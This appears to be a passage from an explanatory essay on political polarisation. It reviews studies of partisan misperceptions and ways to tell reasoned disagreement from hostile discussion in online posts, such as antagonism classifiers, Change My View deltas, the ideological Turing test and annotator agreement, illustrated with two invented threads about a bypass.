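It remains possible that people think badly of the other side because they dislike it. They may then pick the worst estimate that seems plausible, or give a harsh estimate as an insult, as in the partisan cheering that Hannon describes. Lees and colleagues found that people whose dislike grew around the 2020 election also came to exaggerate the other side's dislike more. The growing dislike could have caused the exaggeration, the exaggeration could have caused the dislike, or the election could have caused both.

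An experiment can better test whether beliefs about opponents cause hostility, because the researchers change those beliefs themselves. Dias and colleagues also gave some participants false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought. If such beliefs were driving hostility, it should have risen, but it did not. Distrust of the data, the usual explanation when a correction fails, does not easily explain this result, because the participants accepted the figures.

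It doesn't follow that dislike produces the misperceptions. To test that, researchers would have to make people feel warmer towards the other side without telling them anything about its opinions, and then ask them to estimate those opinions. Something like the video of people getting on well might work.

People can also have sensible reasons for a mistaken estimate. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* points out that Democrats who watched some Republicans storm the US Capitol in January 2021 had good reason to suspect that part of the party rejected democracy, and that voters on both sides infer opponents' values from what party leaders do. People may therefore overestimate how many opponents reject democracy without disliking them first. A survey average will correct the estimate, but it won't change the event that led to it.

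*Partisan Animosity as Blame* describes a vicious circle in which exaggerated beliefs about the other side increase animosity, and animosity strengthens those beliefs. If so, correcting a belief once would have a small effect that faded as the remaining animosity restored the belief. The experiments do show small effects that fade, but they could also fade because people forget the correction.

### How much of the hostility is misperception

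In the largest comparison, correcting beliefs about the other side's policies removed 3.3 of 68.1 points of animosity, or about 5%. If that treatment corrected only half of people's error, correcting all of it might remove roughly 10%. The lasting reduction would be smaller if the effects fade or if participants were trying to please the researchers. Beliefs about what the other side feels may matter more than beliefs about its policies, as Lees and Cikara argue. But the clearest evidence for that in the same comparison is a video in which likeable people learn the truth, and much of its effect may have come from how likeable they were.

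The best corrections removed a larger share of support for undemocratic practices (about a fifth) and for violence (about a quarter) on the day people saw them. A mistaken belief about the other side can increase such support in an obvious way, because people may think they are only preparing to do what the other side is about to do to them. Two weeks later, little of the reduction in support for undemocratic practices remained.

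I doubt that more than a modest part of the dislike between American partisans would disappear if each side saw the other accurately.

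## How to tell reasoned disagreement from polarised discussion in online data

Before paying for a leaflet, Brackwell's council would want to know whether the town's discussions are polarised. It could survey residents, but councils, platforms and researchers often have only what people have posted. Clusters of votes and networks of replies are little help because they don't show what people wrote. Researchers search the text for signs that people misstate their opponents' views, accuse them of bad motives or deny that they are entitled to disagree. They also look for signs of reasoned disagreement, such as concessions.

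### Attacking opponents and criticising them

An opponent of the bypass might write that the council's traffic forecast is hopeless, or that the councillors are enemies of the town. Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, built a measure that separates these two kinds of statement. They call a tweet antagonising if it portrays someone as an enemy or threat, or demeans them personally with insults, ridicule or dehumanising comparisons. They call it criticism if it objects to actions, policies or ideas but still treats the opponent as a legitimate participant in politics.

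They applied this to more than 17 million German tweets on topics that trended between April 2021 and July 2023. The two researchers labelled 1,000 tweets by hand, adjusted the instructions for a language model until its labels came as close to theirs as they could manage, and had the model label the rest. Because the model still made many mistakes, they corrected its totals:

corrected share = share the model flagged in all tweets + (share people flagged in the 1,000 − share the model flagged in the 1,000)

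If the model flagged 40% of all tweets, but flagged 38% of the hand-labelled tweets where people flagged 31%, subtracting the 7-point difference would give a corrected share of 33%. This corrects the overall share but doesn't show which tweets the model got wrong. It also assumes that the model made the same kinds of mistake throughout the period.

| German tweets | Antagonising | Critical |
|---|---|---|
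| All trending topics | 32.7% | 21.1% |
| Trending topics, left-leaning users | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Trending topics, right-leaning users | 48.8% | 18.9% |
| Random sample from four of the months | 18.2% | 12.0% |

Trending topics contained almost twice as much antagonism as ordinary German tweets, and almost twice as much criticism. In both samples, about three in five of the tweets that opposed anyone were antagonising. Trending topics therefore seem to attract more political argument, but not much nastier argument. Criticism also spread more than antagonism. On average, critical tweets got 2.2 times as many retweets as tweets that opposed nobody, and antagonising tweets got 1.6 times as many.

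The difference between left and right is large, but for most of the period the right was in opposition to a government that included two left-leaning parties, and other research has found that opposition parties are less civil. The measure also doesn't take into account whether an attack was deserved. Pournaki and Olbrich accept that denying someone legitimacy may be justified when that person is trying to undermine democracy.

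The measure can mislead in two ways. It puts ridicule in the same category as calling someone an enemy, so the 32.7% probably includes tweets that mock politicians without questioning their right to take part. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who drew a similar distinction between enemies and adversaries, thought that legitimate adversaries could be passionate and harsh. The model can also misclassify a complaint as an attack. The right-wing populist party AfD ranked sixth among the targets of right-leaning users' antagonism, partly because the model counted tweets protesting that other people were persecuting the party.

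### Hostility towards the other side

Fulay and Roy (2023), in *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen for Politicians*, used a simpler measure on a larger collection of about 1 billion tweets and 1.5 billion Reddit comments. They analysed only the 67 million tweets and 30 million comments (about 4% of the total) that named one of 215 American political groups or figures. A language model scored each post 1 if it expressed dislike or distrust of the group or person it named, −1 if it expressed liking or trust, and 0 otherwise. They measured hostility to the other side as the average score of left-leaning users' posts about the right, or of right-leaning users' posts about the left.

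| Who was posting | Average hostility to the other side |
|---|---|
| Politicians on Twitter | 0.65 |
| Partisan users on Twitter | 0.48 |
| Partisan users on Reddit | 0.31 |
| Journalists on Twitter | 0.21 |

Hostility generally rose between 2010 and 2023, and people who joined later were usually at least as hostile as those who joined earlier. Right-leaning users were about twice as likely as left-leaning ones to be hostile about immigration, while left-leaning users were more likely to be hostile about health care. On Twitter, the 10% of users who posted the largest number of negative political tweets wrote 44% of them. The corresponding figure for neutral political tweets was 38%, so most of this concentration arises because a few people write a lot about politics in any tone.

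Different mixes of posts can produce the same average score. A group scores 0.48 if 48% of its posts are hostile and the rest neutral, and also if 60% are hostile and 12% friendly. The measure also doesn't distinguish contempt from a reasoned objection, which is a more serious problem for telling Aldery from Brackwell. Someone who distrusts a party because of its record on hospitals, and explains why, gets the same score as someone who calls its voters vermin. Fulay and Roy also dropped posts that named both a left-wing and a right-wing group, because they couldn't tell which one the feeling was about. This would have removed a post that carefully compared the two parties' policies.

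### The categories in POLAR

Hostility takes several forms, though many studies treat it as one quantity. In *POLAR*, Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2025) had people label about 110,000 texts, mostly from social media, in 22 languages. Annotators decided whether each text was polarised and, if so, whether the division was political, ethnic, religious, sexual or of another kind. In 18 of the languages, they also marked which of six forms the polarisation took. The examples in this table are invented.

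| Form | What annotators look for | How it might look in Brackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | One trait assigned to a whole group | "People on the new estate only care about their cars." |
| Vilification | Demonising a group by exaggeration or fear | "The road lobby wants to destroy this town." |
| Dehumanisation | Comparing people to animals or objects | "The vermin on the planning committee are back." |
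| Extreme language and absolutism | "Always", "never", "worst", us against them | "This is the worst plan anyone has ever proposed." |
| Lack of empathy | No recognition of another viewpoint or experience | "Who cares if the farmer loses a field?" |
| Invalidation | Denying a group's identity or existence | "Newcomers aren't Brackwell people." |

These categories only partly describe polarised discussion. None covers a false statement of what opponents believe, which someone can make in mild language. The fourth would also include an Aldery resident who hates the plan but describes its supporters fairly.

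The dataset isn't designed to show how common polarised texts are. Annotators marked 11% of the Hausa texts and 91% of the Khmer texts as polarised, but the sources differed between languages. For some languages, the team reused hate speech collections or had a language model select texts that were likely to be polarised.

*SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a contest to build software that predicts the labels, for which more than 1,000 people signed up. The contest used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect system and falls when a system misses texts or flags the wrong ones. In English, the best system scored 0.83 at deciding whether a text was polarised, 0.53 at naming the kind of division and 0.51 at recognising the form. Software can therefore detect polarised texts fairly well but is much worse at classifying them. Performance also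 depended on the language. Taken together, the systems recognised 91% of religious polarisation in Hindi and 37% in Telugu.

### Personal attacks on Change My View

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a point called a delta. Moderators delete comments that are rude or that accuse someone of being unwilling to change their view.

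Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *Before Name-calling*, obtained the whole Change My View forum from Reddit, including deleted comments. Of about 2 million posts, moderators had marked 3,866, or 0.2%, as personal attacks. An earlier study had found that 19.5% of comments under news articles were uncivil. Incivility is broader than personal attack, but the gap is so large that Change My View is clearly unusually polite.

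Moderators' labels are a convenient way to find attacks in online discussions because the comments have already been labelled. To check the labels, Habernal and colleagues had paid volunteers judge 452 comments, about half of which moderators had marked as attacks. The volunteers agreed with the moderators 88% of the time. Volunteers also classified what made 400 comments attacks, and the most common feature was a vulgar insult (31%). Attacks without swearing included remarks about the opponent's reading ability (13%), condescension (6.5%) and sarcasm (6.5%).

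In nearly half of the threads with a single attack, the attack was the last comment. Habernal and colleagues link this to the popular belief that people turn to insults when they run out of arguments. But moderators delete attacks, and the deletions may have ended some of these threads. Two thirds of attackers had written nothing earlier in the thread, so an attack may reflect a newcomer's behaviour more than how the people already talking were treating each other.

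### Persuasion on Change My View

Researchers can use deltas to study which replies change minds. Freeborn and colleagues analysed 3,051 opening posts and their replies. A language model coded each reply for ten strategies, and a statistical model estimated how each strategy was related to the chance of a delta. The statistical model's coefficients can be converted into multipliers for the odds of a delta.

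| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient | Odds of a delta multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | 2.4 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | 1.5 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.85 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | 0.69 |
| Deflecting and changing the subject | −0.48 | 0.62 |

If a reply without a concession had a 20% chance of earning a delta, a reply with one would have about a 37% chance. The estimated effects of the strategies are rough, because the statistical model also let them vary with a language model's forecast of whether the thread would end in a delta.

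This does not show that evidence puts people off. The category for challenging arguments includes both pointing out a flaw and dismissing an argument outright, which are very different ways to treat an opponent. The category for reasoning may include replies that only mention evidence. People may also concede more readily to someone who already seems persuadable, so a concession may be a sign that a delta is coming rather than its cause.

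Freeborn and colleagues list other weaknesses. People checked few of the language model's codes, and the same kind of model supplied both the codes and the forecasts. The forecasts were poor, and even after adjustment they did slightly worse than a simple benchmark.

The good faith of discussion on the forum limits how far the results generalise. Its users have asked strangers to change their minds, and moderators remove those who misbehave. Nobody on Brackwell's forum has asked for this, and a concession there might look like weakness or a trick.

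A delta is good evidence that someone listened, but a missing delta doesn't show that they didn't. Anna and Ben, who trusted the same source to different degrees, could answer each other's reasons carefully for a year and still disagree.

### Stating the other side's case

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed another test in 2011, the ideological Turing test. To pass, a person has to argue for the other side so well that its members take them for one of their own. The name comes from the original Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a human.

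For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people in Britain from both sides of the debates over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how far they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them.

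An argument passed the absolute test if people who held the view it imitated rated their agreement with it 6 or 7. It passed the relative test if their rating was at least as high as the average for genuine arguments from their own side, rounded to a whole number.

| Who wrote the imitation | Passed the absolute test | Passed the relative test |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans, arguing as non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
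| Non-vegans, arguing as vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of vaccination, arguing for it | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of vaccination, arguing against it | 49% | 54% |
| Leave voters, arguing for Remain | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters, arguing for Leave | 44% | 66% |

Brand and colleagues interpret these figures as showing high mutual understanding. The relative test is sometimes easy, though. Non-vegans rated genuine arguments against veganism at only 4.49 on average, which rounds to "neither agree nor disagree", so vegans could pass with arguments that non-vegans felt roughly neutral about. But some genuine arguments fall below their own side's average, so even a perfect imitator wouldn't score 100%.

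The Norwegian immigration experiment was less encouraging, because a text classifier could usually tell imagined arguments from real ones. The studies differ in topic and country, but also in what they measured. Brand and colleagues asked whether opponents agreed with an argument, while the classifier tested whether opponents would typically make it, and people can agree with a point they would never have raised.

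People who passed also thought better of their opponents, but how much better depended on the test. Among the people who wrote about veganism, 44% of those who failed the absolute test disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 70% of those who passed. With the relative test, the figures were 56% and 58%. Non-vegans passed the absolute test far more often than vegans, so the gap on that test may exist mostly because non-vegans seldom think vegans immoral. On Brexit, 38% of those who failed and 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant.

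People who often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were also no more likely to pass. On veganism they did worse on the absolute test.

Passing the test is therefore a sign that someone knows the other side's reasons, but only a weak sign that they respect the people who hold them. The raters did not see open contempt, because Brand and colleagues had already removed sarcastic and derogatory remarks from the arguments. For example, one participant had described vaccine refusers as idiots who think they will become magnetic, but the raters saw only a first-person statement of that belief.

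A second experiment supports the separation. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 participants, mostly students, argue for their own side or the opposite one, either in writing or in an anonymous chat. Judges tried to identify who was arguing for the side they opposed. About 60% of those who wrote for the other side felt warmer towards their opponents straight afterwards, but only 38% did a few weeks later. Among those who debated for the other side, the share stayed close to half. The writing sessions took place a year after the first debates and just after a presidential election, so the comparison between the two formats is unreliable. Participants who convinced the judges didn't warm to their opponents any more than the others did.

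### Who changes places with whom

People can change their minds without saying so publicly. Researchers can detect this by asking the same questions before and after a discussion, and they usually compare the spread of answers. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Polarization* that the spread can't show whether anyone reconsidered.

Suppose four residents of Aldery rate the bypass 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, then talk about it. In one version of events they end at 4, 5, 6 and 7, in the same order. Their ratings have simply drawn closer together. In another they end at 5, 4, 7 and 6. The town has the same four ratings as in the first version, but the first two residents have changed places, and so have the last two. Goyal and colleagues call this opinion mixing, and measure it with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

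τ = (pairs of people in the same order as before − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Four people make six pairs. In the first version τ is 6 ÷ 6 = 1. In the second, two pairs have reversed, so τ is (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33. A lower τ means more mixing.

The researchers calculated τ for two large online events that Stanford University's deliberation platform hosted with Meta. Participants read balanced briefings, talked in small groups and put questions to experts. A control group answered the survey twice but did not take part in the events.

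| Event | Participants | τ after deliberation | τ in the control group | Questions with more mixing after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, on safety in virtual worlds | 6,342 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 69 of 71 |
| 2023, on generative AI | 1,529 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 41 of 44 |

Deliberation slightly increased mixing on nearly every question. The controls' figure of 0.30 means that about 35% of pairs swapped places when people answered again, so survey answers are unstable even without deliberation. Deliberation raised the share to about 38%.

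The spread of answers narrowed slightly on almost every question in the control groups, but widened on 39% of the questions among people who had deliberated in 2022. By the usual measure those discussions were polarising, although the participants also reconsidered more than the controls did.

Mixing alone doesn't show why people's opinions changed. In a third event, with 617 participants at American colleges, Goyal and colleagues had a language model label 6,232 statements for how far they supported a proposal and whether they gave examples. Opinion moved further towards a proposal in groups that had spoken up for it more, and the link was stronger where speakers backed their views with examples. The link also held among members who had said nothing. Novel arguments made no detectable difference. This event had no control group, and the people who spoke for a proposal may already have been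 moving towards it.

The bigger obstacle with ordinary forum data is that measuring mixing requires private answers from the same people before and after the discussion, which the posts don't contain.

### How far people and models agree on the labels

Most of these measures start from labels that people gave to texts, and people often disagree about which label fits. Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pournaki and Olbrich agreed on the label for 74% of their 1,000 tweets. If they had labelled at random, using each label as often as they did, they would have agreed on about 40%, so kappa is (74 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.57.

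| Source | What people had to decide | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Habernal and colleagues | Is this a personal attack? | 0.79 |
| Pournaki and Olbrich | Is this tweet antagonising, critical or neither? | 0.57 |
| Goyal and colleagues | Does this statement support or oppose the proposal? | 0.56 |
| Naseem and colleagues, English | Is this text polarised? | 0.39 |
| Naseem and colleagues, German | Is this text polarised? | 0.10 |

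The figures are slightly different statistics, and the highest also measures agreement between the pooled verdicts of two groups of six people, which are steadier than individual verdicts. Still, people seem to agree more on a concrete question, such as whether someone insulted their opponent, than on whether a text is polarised.

A language model can look more reliable than the people it learned from. In a study by Goyal and colleagues, four raters agreed unanimously on only 15 of 40 statements. Goyal and colleagues compared the model with each rater in turn, using the other three as the standard. The model came closer in 36 cases and the person in 10, with 114 ties. The model is therefore a good stand-in for the average rater, but the average rater may still be wrong. The best contest system for German scored 0.76 on POLAR's labels, even though the people who made those labels had hardly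 agreed with each other.

Disagreement between annotators can itself be informative. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, examined four collections of texts that people had labelled for toxicity or hate speech. Annotators' gender and race consistently accounted for some of the splits, and the differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as very religious and irreligious people. A majority vote hides these differences. If three men see a harmless joke and two women see an insult, a majority vote labels the comment harmless. But no grouping could explain the splits on some comments, at least with only about five annotators per comment. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that reliable results need up to about 20 annotators per comment, and hardly any dataset has that many.

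### Polite contempt and angry fairness

Coders have most trouble when a text's tone doesn't match its content. Pournaki and Olbrich often disagreed about whether a sarcastic tweet was criticism or ridicule. In one POLAR text, the writer says only that they got a tan in the resort of Bodrum and don't queue at the hospital. All three annotators called it polarised because they recognised a jibe about the privileges that immigrants supposedly enjoy. Annotators who didn't know the local argument would have read it as a remark about a holiday. The same annotators split over a question about whether new citizens should wait ten years to vote, although its political content is much more obvious.

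Civil wording is still some evidence of reasoned disagreement. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) compared controversial posts that attracted toxic replies with ones that didn't. Posts that asked questions, hedged, explained themselves or thanked people tended to attract less toxicity, and posts that called people names attracted more. These are correlations between a post's wording and its replies, and they don't show what the writer thinks of the readers.

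The opposite mistake is to treat anger as contempt. Readers overestimate how outraged writers feel, and software trained on readers' labels may make the same error. A furious resident can still report an opponent's reasons accurately, answer them and concede points.

### Two threads about a bypass

A combined test could score a thread on whether people describe the opposing view accurately, whether they attribute it to bad motives, whether they respond to reasons and whether anyone changes their mind. Two invented threads about a bypass show how it might work. Each has six posts by four people, two for the bypass and two against.

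In the Aldery thread, Ruth writes that she is furious about the lorries passing the school gates. Tom calls the bypass a stupid waste of money. He adds that he also wants the safe walk to school Ruth is asking for, but that the bypass in the next valley filled with traffic within ten years. Ruth admits that she didn't know it had filled so fast, and suggests banning lorries from the high street as well as building the bypass. Joe snaps that nobody ever enforces such bans, and that the road would still wreck the water meadow. Anna acknowledges that Joe is trying to save the meadow and that it would suffer, but says a child's safety matters more to her. Ruth finally says that Tom has changed her mind on one point. She still wants the bypass, but only with a ban that someone enforces.

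The Brackwell thread is more polite. Clare thanks the council for its hard work and says the bypass would take lorries away from the school. Eve thanks Clare for her kind words and says the contractor is known to buy a very good lunch. David says he quite understands why people want to keep the view from their back windows. Frank posts traffic counts showing that the bypass in the next valley filled within ten years. Clare says she is sure Frank's figures will interest people who have time for them. Eve wishes everyone a pleasant weekend, including those who would like to see the whole valley under concrete.

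| Signal | What to count | Aldery | Brackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the opposing view | Descriptions of the other side's view that its holders accept | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Motive attribution | Posts that explain a view by a bad motive | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Response to reasons | Reasons that someone on the other side answers | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Change of mind | People who say they have changed part of their view | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

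Both threads end as they began, with two people for the bypass and two against, so a pollster would find no difference between them. A program that counted angry words would probably rate the Brackwell thread as the better discussion.

A more careful program might do the same. *Measuring Social Media Polarization Using Large Language Models and Heuristic Rules* (Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether two tweets take the same side, whether either expresses negative emotion and whether they agree. A fixed table converts these answers into a polarisation score. Polite disagreement between opposing sides is labelled "Respectful Disagreement" and scores 4. The same disagreement with negative emotion in either tweet is labelled "Heated Conflict" and scores 8. Ruth and Tom's first exchange would score 8, and Clare's reply to Frank would score 4 if the model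 took her politeness at face value.

The four counts also depend on judgement. If a coder decided that Frank's traffic counts answer Clare's point about lorries, Brackwell's score for responding to reasons would rise from 0 of 2 to 1 of 2. In a thread this short, one decision can change the result. Aldery's good scores also don't show that its residents formed their opinions well. Anna, for example, may have copied her opinion from a neighbour and still discuss it courteously.

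### Which parts of the test have been checked

Researchers have tested each of the four signals to some extent, but usually in another setting.

Accuracy has the most direct support, because Brand and colleagues had real opponents rate the imitations. But their participants were answering a survey question, with no audience to impress or argument to win. No one has shown that people who pass in a survey also describe their opponents fairly when arguing on a forum.

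The evidence on motive attribution covers its rude forms. Volunteers and moderators largely agree on what a personal attack is, at least on Change My View, and software can recognise antagonising tweets moderately well. David's remark about the back windows contains no insult, so it would be hard for any of these systems to classify. Human coders also disagree about remarks of this kind.

Response to reasons is the weakest of the four. Language models have labelled concessions on Change My View and examples in deliberations, but a post can contain either and still ignore what the previous person said. Judging whether a reply answers a reason requires reading both. Pournaki and Olbrich's annotators and model labelled each tweet on its own, as most of these systems do.

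A delta clearly records that someone changed their mind, but ordinary forums have no such custom, and people who reconsider without saying so don't show up in the data. Measuring opinion mixing would identify them only if someone had also surveyed them.

Nobody has validated this combination of four scores. The scoring rules above are an illustration, and adding the four counts into one number would be arbitrary, as was the researchers' choice of 4 and 8 in Chowdhury and colleagues' table. In a proper trial, about 20 people would score each of several hundred real threads. Researchers would then privately ask the people who wrote in those threads what they thought of their opponents, and whether their opponents had described their views correctly. The four scores would be worth the extra work only if they predicted the answers better than a count of rude words did.
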